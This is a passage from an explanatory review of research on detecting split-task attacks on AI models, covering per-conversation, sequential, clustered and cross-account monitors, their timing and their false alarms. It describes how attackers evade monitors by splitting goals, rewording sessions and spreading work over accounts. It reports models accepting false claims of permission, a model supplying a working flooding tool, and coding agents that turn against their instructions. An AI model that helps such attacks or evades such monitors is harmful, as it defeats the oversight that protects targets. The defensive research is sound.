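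Mehta and colleagues also trained seven detectors on records of the agents' tool use, with each user's sessions available together. The detectors had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96. F1 combines recall with precision (here, the share of flagged events that belong to an attack), and a perfect detector scores 1. At least in this dataset, then, detectors that could examine the wider record found the evidence missing from each fragment.

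The harmless records make those scores hard to interpret. The attack records came from agents running the fragments in an isolated test environment, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the harmless ones without running anything. A detector could score well by learning to tell real records from invented ones. The researchers matched the two sets on features such as length, but they acknowledge that other differences may remain.

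Three of the detectors were standard classifiers, of a kind that usually processes each event separately. They scored 0.88 to 0.91, while the four designed to use links between events scored 0.94 to 0.96. If the standard classifiers did process events separately, most of the difference between the attack and harmless records was visible without joining any sessions.

The results for individual campaigns also show how much rarity matters. When the researchers compared one campaign at a time with all the harmless test events, the best detector's F1 score ranged from 0.81 down to 0.06, although its accuracy stayed near 95 percent. The lowest score was for a campaign with very few events. If the detector caught most of those events, only about 3 percent of its flags were correct.

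### What defenders saw in real attacks

Benchmarks remove most of the clues that come with real traffic, such as its timing and volume. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a fuller account of the September 2025 attacks on about 30 organisations, shows how useful those clues can be. The attackers' software kept track of the campaign and combined results from many sessions, so Claude carried out parts of the plan without access to the whole.

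The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone could send by hand. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which indicated that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a human reader. A defender could notice these patterns of use without recognising the purpose of any one request.

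They appeared too late to prevent all the harm. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and took ten days after detection to map the full operation, banning accounts as it found them. A more patient attacker could have sent fewer requests, though this would have slowed the campaign.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the method it had described in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. In one group, a lead agent divided work among many subagents and kept target lists and stolen credentials between sessions.

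The same report describes a buyer seeking equipment for Russian government and defence customers. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier details each seemed mundane. But the buyer's briefings to a director openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. The briefings and requests together were much better evidence than the requests alone.

Combining the evidence did not always show what a user intended. Anthropic describes five cases of potentially dangerous biological research and says that sophisticated users can make each interaction look beneficial while the wider context reveals warning signs. One investigation began after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and the concern grew because the work was planned at a military research institute. But Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists in these cases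 intended harm.

An account can also represent more than one person. In another biology case, one account passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A safeguard that treated the account as one user could have combined innocent requests from several people into a plan that none of them had.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group Talos, examines logs that coding assistants left on attackers' machines. These logs could include operations that no AI company had caught, but they overrepresent attackers careless enough to leave logs where researchers could collect them.

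Talos found that some attackers had split risky work across sessions and files, and that models generally provided little resistance. Splitting was only one reason for this, because many users claimed to have permission and the models often accepted the claim. The logs therefore do not show how much of the attackers' success came from hiding the goal and how much from models accepting a false explanation for a fairly obvious goal.

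The clearest example of splitting was an automated toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. The toolkit's operators broke into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no evidence of refusals in that operation, which fits the DecompBench results, but Talos could not calculate a refusal rate because it did not have a count of all the requests.

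Models did object in some of the other logs, where the evidence was visible to them. One asked for proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems. Another helped a user build a tool for overloading websites, supposedly to test the user's own network. It began to resist as later messages made that story less believable, but it had already supplied a basic working version.

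## Whether a monitor reading the conversation catches the build-up in time

The user with the website tool got a basic working version because the model began to resist too late. A monitor that reads the whole session could still stop such a conversation, but it can also flag it too late. Recall doesn't measure this delay, because it counts a flag on the last message the same as a flag on the third.

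### From scores to a flag

Suppose Priya reads Tom's chat with Maria over his shoulder. After each of Maria's questions, Priya rereads the whole chat and rates from 1 to 10 how likely it is that Maria is after the secret. Her ratings for the four questions are 2, 4, 7 and 9. If she has decided to step in at 6, she interrupts at the third question, before Tom has said when the guests arrive. If she waits for an 8, she interrupts at the fourth, and she is in time only if Tom hasn't already answered.

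Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by what it reads, when it scores and how it scores. After every message, their sequential monitor gives a language model the whole conversation so far. The model writes two or three sentences about what the requests achieve together, then gives a score. With most models, the researchers repeat this five times and compare the average score with the threshold.

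In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth of text, compared with 30 if it reads each message once. This is one reason developers would like to use small, cheap models as monitors.

A flag is also more useful if it comes before the user receives the reply. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that holds back each reply until its check is complete. *THRD* checks replies after the user has received them, so a flag affects only the next turn. *THRD* accepts this delay because one reply in a gradual attack rarely completes the harm.

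### Small monitors on split tasks

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026), Chen, Joshi and colleagues introduce DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. Unlike the tests that clear the history between parts, DecomposedHarm presents all the parts in the same context, so they can be read together. The split tasks still succeeded against GPT-4o 87 percent of the time on average.

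The researchers then added a small language model that rereads the user's requests as each new one arrives. With a carefully written prompt, it reached a defence success rate of 93 percent, better than both the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90 percent and delay by half. The monitor remained robust when the attacker mixed in many unrelated requests. The researchers conclude that this kind of defence is "surprisingly easy".

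The scoring makes catching the build-up in time look somewhat easier than it is. Each task has a mark at the part where the harmful goal becomes achievable, and any flag up to that point counts as a success, even one on the first request. The 93 percent is therefore good evidence that the monitor is seldom late, but it doesn't show whether the requests so far justified the flag.

Pramod and colleagues reused the prompts and the agent tasks with Gemma 4, an open 26-billion-parameter Google model, as the monitor. With the plainest prompt, the monitor caught 94 percent of harmful conversations while flagging no more than 10 percent of harmless ones. It did worse with prompts that included worked examples, because it gave the highest possible score to between 10 and 31 percent of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep false alarms within the 10 percent limit.

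The claim about unrelated requests had stronger support. When Pramod and colleagues inserted harmless requests into about half the gaps between harmful ones, recall fell by only 1 to 5 points.

### What earlier messages add

With Gemma 4, a monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78 percent of harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent. The sequential monitor caught 96 percent. Both used the same language model, so the difference comes from what each monitor read and what it was prompted to judge.

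Reading more of the conversation can also reduce false alarms. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports a detector's results with and without the user's earlier messages. Including them cut the false-positive rate from 51 to 22 percent and the share of attacks missed from 6.3 to 4.2 percent. These percentages fit a test of 224 conversations, in which the detector wrongly flagged 18 harmless conversations instead of 42 and missed 6 attacks instead of 9. The drop in false alarms is convincing, though the drop in missed attacks could be chance. At least the detector did not miss more attacks, as it would have if the researchers had just raised the threshold.

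SpecGuard gives a cleaner comparison because it uses explicit rules. It records 15 kinds of fact about a conversation, such as whether the user has established a harmful aim and whether the reply gives detailed steps. Ten rules describe forbidden combinations of these facts, four within a single turn and six across two neighbouring turns. Some facts carry information forward from earlier in the conversation. Adding the six cross-turn rules caught 381 more of 5,666 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 20 more of 4,409 harmless ones.

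Another approach keeps a running total. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here Λₜ is the risk score at turn *t*, in log odds, and κ is its average in harmless conversations. Adding log odds multiplies the odds, so this resembles the calculation with seven requests. Subtracting κ keeps the total near zero in an ordinary conversation.

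The numbers below are invented, with an alarm at 2.

| Turn | Escalating conversation: Λₜ − κ | Total | Harmless conversation: Λₜ − κ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

No single turn in the escalating conversation is much riskier than the riskiest turn in the harmless one, but only the escalating conversation sets off the alarm. The total can't fall below zero. If it could, someone might chat innocently for fifty turns and lower it so far that later harmful turns wouldn't set off the alarm.

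### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues test timing by marking a "harm window" in each harmful conversation. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes with the action that achieves the user's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside this window.

In one conversation of 72 messages, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and completes a theft of company data at message 68. A flag is on time if it comes between messages 25 and 68, so one at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late.

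The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The sequential monitor judges the intention behind the requests, while another version reads the same text but judges only the agent's latest action. In another design, one step copies out suspicious quotations and a second scores them without reading the conversation.

| Monitor (Gemma 4) | Recall | Highest share of first flags inside the window |
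|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, judging intention | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, judging the latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Both columns show shares of harmful conversations, with a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent. The monitor with the highest recall has the worst timing. However, the researchers chose the best threshold for each figure separately, so a monitor may not be able to achieve both figures in its row at once. They also chose each threshold using the same conversations on which they measured the figure.

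They also set thresholds in advance from a separate group of harmless conversations, as an operator would have to. This gives a more realistic estimate of where in a conversation the first flag appears.

| Monitor (Gemma 4) | Before the window | Inside | After | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Whole conversation, judging intention | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
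| Whole conversation, judging the latest action | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Quotations from the conversation | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

Late flags are very rare. If "in time" means before the user's goal is complete, the first two columns both count, and the sequential monitor succeeds in about 93 percent of harmful conversations. It scores poorly on the window almost entirely because it flags too soon.

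The threshold explains part of this. Only the first flag counts, and a threshold low enough to catch the subtlest conversations often triggers that flag early in the more obvious ones. Raising the threshold moves some of those flags into the window, but the monitor then misses the subtle cases.

The scoring method explains another part. The window always starts at one of the agent's messages, but the sequential monitor also scores the user's. It often flags the user's request just before the agent agrees to it, which is too early to count, although an operator would be unlikely to mind a flag one message before the harmful action. Counting only the scores on the agent's messages raised the monitor's best share inside the window from 17 to 41 percent.

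The scoring can also be too generous to flags inside the window. In the 72-message example, a monitor that first flags at message 67 gets full credit, even though the agent has by then sent the emails, collected passwords and logged in to the company's systems.

### Early warnings and lucky guesses

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner. One was not based on anything harmful. With 21 cases the proportions are rough, but they suggest that most early flags have a real basis.

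Researchers disagree about whether such flags deserve credit.

Yan and colleagues measure how early a monitor flags a conversation by its "detection lead", the number of turns between the first flag and the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers judge harmful. SafeDream's average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns on three test sets. Five guard models that assessed each turn separately had average leads from −0.07 to −0.89 turns, so on average they flagged after the harmful reply. SafeDream gains some of its lead by simulating how the conversation might continue with harmful and with harmless requests. If the two simulated continuations differ sharply, it flags the conversation before the running total reaches the threshold.

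The system in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates after each turn the probability that harm will appear one turn later, two turns later, and so on. It predicted 88.3 percent of later failures, 2.41 turns ahead on average, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3 percent.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, show what can go wrong with rewarding early flags. They studied coding agents that turn against their instructions, which is a different problem from users who hide a goal. A guard with 847 text patterns flagged 86 percent of the bad runs but also 78 percent of the clean ones. Most of its flags on bad runs came before the agent had done anything wrong, and its timing was no better than picking a step at random. Felicia and colleagues therefore give no credit for a flag before the first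 bad step.

| Measure | First flag before the harm starts | First flag when the harm starts | First flag long afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' scoring | Full credit | Full credit | None |
| Detection lead (Yan and colleagues) | More credit the earlier it comes | Zero | Negative |
| Early intervention rate (Felicia and colleagues) | None | Full credit, up to three steps later | None |
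| Harm window (Pramod and colleagues) | None | Full credit | None once the goal is complete |

The studies also use different starting points. Chen and colleagues mark the request that makes the whole goal achievable, which can come well after the first harmful action. Shen and colleagues' TurnGate system watches for the reply that would complete what the user needs, which is also later than the opening of the harm window. *StepSafe* (2026) counts an attack as stopped if the monitor intervenes at or before the harmful step, and scores timing by the distance from that step. It uses this distance partly because its test runs are short, with few actions before the harmful step.

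Detection lead is meaningful only alongside the false-positive rate, because a monitor that flagged every conversation at the first message would have an excellent lead. The choice of harmless conversations used to measure that rate matters just as much. Pramod and colleagues used ordinary multi-step tasks, which a monitor could avoid flagging just by recognising that the subject is safe. Such a monitor might still flag an innocent person who asks about something sensitive. Yan and colleagues matched their harmless conversations to the harmful ones by topic, and SafeDream flagged only 7 to 8 percent of them. Lin and colleagues rewrote risky turns to serve legitimate safety purposes. Both sets of results are therefore better evidence that a monitor can give early warning of harm instead of reacting to the topic.

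A milder response than blocking would also reduce the harm done by mistaken early flags. In an example from Miah and colleagues, a conversation about computer security narrows towards ways of evading protection. By the second turn their model identifies a harmful direction, but it doesn't refuse yet because it can still give a useful answer without operational detail. A monitor that can only pass or block must either act on weak evidence or ignore it.

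### Conversations that end in a refusal

Pramod and colleagues also tested how monitors respond when the agent refuses. They copied harmful conversations up to the agent's first harmful commitment and replaced that step with a refusal. Since the agent then does nothing harmful, they counted any flag as a false positive.

Monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these conversations on most models. The sequential monitor, which judges intention, flagged between 82 and 99 percent on the nine models where its threshold was usable. It even gave the agent's refusal a high score, usually between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10, because the refusal names the harm the agent is declining to do and the monitor treats this as confirmation of harmful intent.

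These results partly repeat the finding about early flags. Each copied conversation is identical to the original until the refusal, so the monitor gives the shared messages the same scores. Almost all the flags from the action-judging monitors fall on those messages, and at the same threshold these flags are the early flags from the original conversations counted again.

It's also debatable whether flagging a refused attempt is a mistake. The user did ask for harmful help, and a company that links accounts might want to keep a record of the attempt. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label a conversation as an attack if the user had harmful intent, while others require the assistant to have produced something forbidden. Only one of SpecGuard's three test sets counts refused attacks as attacks,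 so flagging one could be scored as correct on that test and as a false alarm on the other two.

These flags are a burden, though, for an operator who wants to stop harm as it happens. Each one interrupts a conversation the model has already handled, or sends it to review, and takes attention away from conversations the model has not handled.

### Judging what the agent does

Asking the monitor to judge the agent's actions reduces detection very little when the user is the attacker. On Gemma 4, the AUC (the chance that the monitor scores a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one) fell from 0.960 to 0.952. The monitor still reads the user's messages, but only as context.

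Judging actions instead of intentions helps much more when the danger comes from someone other than the user. In a prompt injection attack, a third party hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. Pramod and colleagues included 2,828 conversations containing such an instruction. The intention-judging monitor had an AUC of 0.521, barely better than guessing, because it reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. The action-judging monitor scored 0.985, and its first flag fell inside the window in up to 95 percent of the attacks.

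The same kind of monitor achieved at most 43 percent on split tasks, so how well monitors handle timing depends on the type of attack. Timing is difficult in split tasks mainly because the build-up has no sharp beginning. An injected agent goes from innocent work to a harmful action in one step, and the window is usually two messages long. A split task passes through preparation that is hard to classify, and the window has a median length of ten messages.

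SpecGuard focuses most heavily on actions. Its rules can apply only after the assistant has given substantive help, so a suspicious request alone never triggers a flag. It also records an effective refusal as a separate fact. This should reduce flags on refused requests. But SpecGuard can't warn anyone before the first substantive reply, so holding that reply back is important.

### What a larger monitor adds

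If stronger models will detect hidden goals, as some expect, larger monitors should do better. Pramod and colleagues ran the three main designs on four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family, and also tested two commercial models.

| Monitor model | Recall, latest message only | Recall, judging intention | Recall, judging actions | Best share inside the window, judging actions | Refused conversations flagged, judging actions |
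|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 69% | 88% | 78% | 47% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 73% | 94% | 90% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 70% | 97% | 93% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 84% | 97% | 95% | 52% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 97% | 96% | 49% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 55% | 55% | 43% | 2% |

Larger Qwen models caught more of the harmful conversations, by 17 points for the monitor that judges actions and 9 points for the one that judges intention. Most of the gain came between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Timing hardly improved. The rise from 47 to 52 percent inside the window could be chance in a test with 512 harmful conversations, and the largest Qwen model flagged slightly more refused conversations than the smallest.

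Reading the whole conversation helped detection at least as much as using a larger model. The smallest Qwen monitor caught 88 percent of harmful conversations when it read every message, compared with 84 percent for a model more than 13 times its size that read only the latest message.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably better at detecting harmful conversations than its 55 percent detection rate suggests, since its AUC of about 0.95 was similar to that of the other models. It scored only a quarter of the conversations, and gave each message a single whole-number score instead of an average of five. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14 percent of harmless conversations, so the researchers had to use 10, which flagged none of the harmless conversations but only 55 percent of the harmful ones. The high threshold also explains why it flagged so few refusals.

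Size made a much bigger difference for prompt injection. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, the action-judging monitor's recall rose from 46 to nearly 100 percent, and its best share inside the window rose from 26 to 94 percent. Larger models seem much better at recognising that a single action is wrong. On split tasks, even a small model that reads everything can detect that something is wrong, but no model of any size tested could reliably identify when the problem began.

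Step-by-step reasoning did little to improve detection. Pramod and colleagues compared Chen and colleagues' prompts with versions that asked the model to reason first. With Gemma 4, reasoning raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 but produced 49 to 80 times as much output. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, it lowered the AUC slightly for every prompt and produced 38 to 113 times as much output.

In the tests by Felicia and colleagues, a larger model was not clearly better either. Claude Opus 4 flagged 93 percent of the cases it detected within three steps of the first bad action, compared with 89 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but it had slightly lower recall and cost 50 times as much. With 108 bad runs, the differences in speed and recall could be due to chance.

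None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026 as monitors. Recall on split tasks is already close to the maximum, so a stronger monitor could improve it only slightly. It could still detect the build-up earlier, or distinguish an innocent project from a harmful one that begins the same way.

### Conversations written and labelled by models

In the split-task conversations of Pramod and colleagues, one Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and the results of every tool they used. The model knew the user's harmful goal and sometimes acted on it before the user had asked, which monitors might have noticed. To check, the researchers rewrote 50 conversations without telling the model the goal. The sequential monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before the rewrite, so the model's knowledge of the goal probably explains little of the monitor's success. The monitor designs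 also ranked in much the same order when built on other companies' models.

The timing labels are less certain. Claude Opus 5 decided where each window opens, and it found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful conversations. The recall and timing figures exclude those 105. A model from OpenAI labelled 40 of the same conversations and chose the same message in 27. The two models disagreed mostly about whether an action was harmful, not about when it happened. Given this disagreement, a monitor shouldn't be expected to match either model perfectly. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the best share inside the window by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors tested this way, without changing their ranking.

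False-positive rates are the figures most likely to change outside the laboratory, because real users wander between subjects, make jokes and paste in other people's writing. The single-request detector that Sheta and colleagues tested wrongly flagged a far larger share of real conversations than of model-written ones. That detector worked very differently from a prompted monitor, so the gap may be smaller here, but a monitor held to a 10 percent false-positive rate on synthetic conversations may still exceed it in use.

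The attackers in these conversations also follow a fixed script. In a small experiment, Pramod and colleagues had a model reword parts of stored conversations without changing the agent's harmful actions, and the reworded versions rarely got past the monitors. A live attacker could change the requests themselves. The researchers point to a related test in which the agent is the attacker and chooses its own actions. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to flag only 1 percent of harmless runs, missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten attempts at each.

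## Whether evidence can be joined across sessions and accounts

Maria's acquaintances could work out what she is after by sharing what each of them knows. To do the same, a company with millions of users has to keep some evidence from every conversation and decide which conversations to examine together. Rereading everything after each new request would be too slow, and the company often can't tell which accounts belong to the same person.

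### A buffer of each user's most suspicious requests

A fair test of such a monitor needs tasks that somebody would have a reason to split. Such a task must be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, and a well-guarded model must refuse it when asked directly. Many existing tests don't meet both conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in a leading collection on hazardous knowledge.

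*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to meet both conditions. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rewrite existing multiple-choice biology questions to be more harmful, then filtered the results.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 |
| Strong models that are willing to answer all agree on the answer | 4,042 |
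| A safety-trained Claude model refuses | 1,227 |
| Weaker models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The researchers also kept 15 questions on cybersecurity. They treated agreement among the strong models as a sign that an answer was correct, so a few accepted answers may be wrong.

GPT-5 refused nearly all the biology questions when asked directly and got about 1 percent right. A small model that split the questions, sent the parts to GPT-5 and combined the replies got 45 percent right, compared with about 25 percent for guessing.

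In the detection tests, the harmless requests were parts of the original, milder questions on the same subjects, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising the topic. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 when it read one request at a time, and 0.76 after training on similar examples.

The researchers keep a buffer of each user's 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores, however old they are. Showing the classifier the user's last 30 requests would be simpler, but a user who sends mostly harmless requests would push the harmful ones out. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious request, and labels the user harmful or harmless. The service refuses further requests from a user labelled harmful.

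Suppose a user sends 400 requests, and seven of them, evenly spread, belong to a harmful task. The last 30 requests contain about 0.5 harmful requests on average. A buffer that keeps the 30 requests scored most suspicious contains all seven unless more than 23 harmless requests score higher than the lowest-scoring of the seven.

| Model making the decision | AUC, one request at a time | AUC with the buffer |
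|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters, trained on similar examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained five times as much from the buffer as the smaller one. This gives some support to the view that stronger models will detect hidden goals if another part of the system first collects the evidence.

The buffer still produced far too many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of harmful users, only 13 to 19 percent of its flags were correct. The paper calls the other 81 to 87 percent false-positive rates, but they are the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users flagged.

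### Reading a selection or the whole history

Leading models can now read a million or more tokens at once, so a company could skip the buffer and give a model everything a user has sent. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared the two approaches on 26 attacks spread over many sessions and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the decision each time. Azarafrooz also had another model reword suspicious sessions until Claude no longer flagged them individually. This worked for every suspicious session in 12 of the 26 attacks.

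| What Claude read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| Every message in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

The fall in the first row is expected, because the attacks were reworded to evade the monitor that reads single sessions. The second row is more surprising, because Claude missed half of the reworded attacks even though every history fitted easily into its context window. In six of the attacks it missed, Claude flagged at least one session when reading it alone but not when reading it with all the others. The many innocent-looking sessions apparently made the few suspicious ones seem unimportant.

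The model caught six more reworded attacks when given the selection of 50 messages than when given the full history. With only 26 attacks, chance could just about explain that difference, and the two arrangements also used different prompts. Even so, these results are evidence against giving a strong model the whole record and expecting it to find the plan.

### Joining requests by their content

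A per-user buffer does not help if the user sends each request from a new account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) instead join similar requests, regardless of who sent them.

For each request, a standard monitor first reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It compares this embedding, *e*, with the centre, *c*, of each existing cluster, which is a group of similar conversations from any number of accounts:

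similarity = e · c

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If no cluster's similarity reaches a set level, the conversation starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the most similar cluster and shifts that cluster's centre slightly. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations and discards duplicates.

For most requests, the process ends there. The system calls a second language model if a request is very suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright. It also does so when the *k* highest suspicion scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, θ:

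s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > θ

Each of these scores must also exceed a minimum. Suppose *k* is 4, θ is 2 and the minimum is 0.4. If four conversations score 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45, their total of 2.1 triggers a review. A monitor that refuses only above 0.8 would have allowed all four. The second model reads the new request and the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster, then allows or refuses the request.

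This is fast because the system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation. The added delay was negligible for about 99 percent of traffic, and the rest had to wait for the second model.

To test the monitor, the researchers built an automated attack that spreads cybersecurity exercises over several accounts. A standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier ones. The researchers then hid the attack conversations among harmless ones from coding agents and web chats.

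| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | Online stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Online stateful | 66% | 1.5% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, even if the attacker completes the others. The researchers also report that the stateful monitor caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. In one comparison with 100 times as much harmless traffic, their measure of delay fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. That measure treats a missed attack as caught at the end, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks.

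Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, but the figures in the table don't show this clearly. Both monitors caught fewer attacks at the higher level of traffic, and the stateful monitor's lead over the standard one stayed at roughly 10 points. The two levels are hard to compare because the monitors refused different shares of harmless conversations. Real services would be a harder test than either level, since harmful users are probably much rarer than 1 in 100.

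Joining requests by content can also miss the connection between requests about different things. Maria's questions about Saturday, folding chairs and bakeries could easily end up in three clusters. The researchers acknowledge that their method works only when the parts of a task leave repeated, related evidence. Their cybersecurity exercises suit it well because several parts of an exercise often concern the same file.

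Six testers with full access to the monitor spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that superficial wording changes could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several related clusters instead of one.

The testers also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught people who kept trying variations of an ordinary attack from different accounts, even though they had not split the attack into smaller requests. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, whereas a longer history within one conversation helped only at first. The sceptics argue that attacks in long conversations succeed mainly because the attacker gets more tries. If they are right, a monitor that can join those tries has a good chance of catching the attacker, even if each try takes place in a new session.

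### A record that never resets

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman proposed in August 2026, doesn't keep any messages. It keeps a list of what each user has obtained. Experts first write down the components that each harmful task requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's output, but not the user's requests, and answers yes (1) or no (0) for each component. Magnet then combines the answers from all of a user's sessions:

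V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Here v₁ is the list of answers from the first session and V is the user's record. An entry in V becomes 1 the first time a session supplies the corresponding component, and it stays 1. Magnet flags the user once V contains a fixed share of the components of any task on the experts' list.

Suppose a task needs five components, A to E, and the operator sets the share at 80 percent.

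| Session | What the session supplied | Record for A, B, C, D, E | Share obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% |
| 2 | Nothing on the list | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% |
| 3 | C | 1 0 1 0 0 | 40% |
| 4 | A again | 1 0 1 0 0 | 40% |
| 5 | B | 1 1 1 0 0 | 60% |
| 6 | E | 1 1 1 0 1 | 80% (flagged) |

Sessions 2 and 4 change nothing, though in a buffer of limited size they could have pushed out something important. A reviewer can also see exactly why Magnet flagged the user, which is harder with a single suspicion score.

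Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model and list of components for each. The first judged every session separately. The second, a compression-based detector, kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the harmful components and gave one verdict on them. The third was Magnet. The paper doesn't give the counts in the table, but they match its percentages exactly if half the scenarios were attacks.

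| Detector | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught, of 168 | Harmless scenarios flagged, of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 0.61 | 75 | 3 |
| Compression-based | 72.0% | 0.82 | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 0.84 | 126 | 6 |

Both detectors that joined sessions caught far more attacks than the one that did not. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compression-based detector, a difference that could easily be chance. The compression-based detector also differed slightly from the one Azarafrooz had tested, which kept 50 messages and ranked them differently.

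The experiment favoured all three detectors in one respect. The attacks pursued only two harmful goals, and experts had already listed the components of both. Magnet can't detect a task that isn't on its list.

Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors, although Isak and Dressman had expected it to make the compression-based detector do worse. In a second test, they filled the history with copies of one session.

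| Copies of the session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, compression-based | 59% | 70% | 64% | 71% | 44% | 43% |
| Recall, Magnet | 73% | 70% | 65% | 62% | 66% | 66% |

The compression-based detector did much worse once there were at least 20 copies, enough to fill all 20 places in its buffer. This supports the researchers' explanation that the copies displaced other evidence. The problem is fairly easy to fix, since the online monitor already discards duplicates. Magnet's recall should not have changed, because a repeated component adds nothing to the record, but it varied by 11 points, which shows how noisy these figures are.

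A record that never resets could also make harmless long-term users look suspicious. Suppose each session has a 1 percent chance of supplying any given component for an innocent reason, independently of the other components. A user would then have a 0.04 percent chance of accumulating at least four of the five components after 10 sessions, 8 percent after 50 and 40 percent after 100. Real chances would depend on how specialised the components are. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attacks, but they don't report following harmless users over such long periods. An operator could let old entries expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for them to disappear.

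### Tracking intent or accumulated capability

Azarafrooz wants monitors to infer intent from what the user asks, but Isak and Dressman want them to track capability, meaning the useful outputs a user has accumulated, whatever the user's stated purpose.

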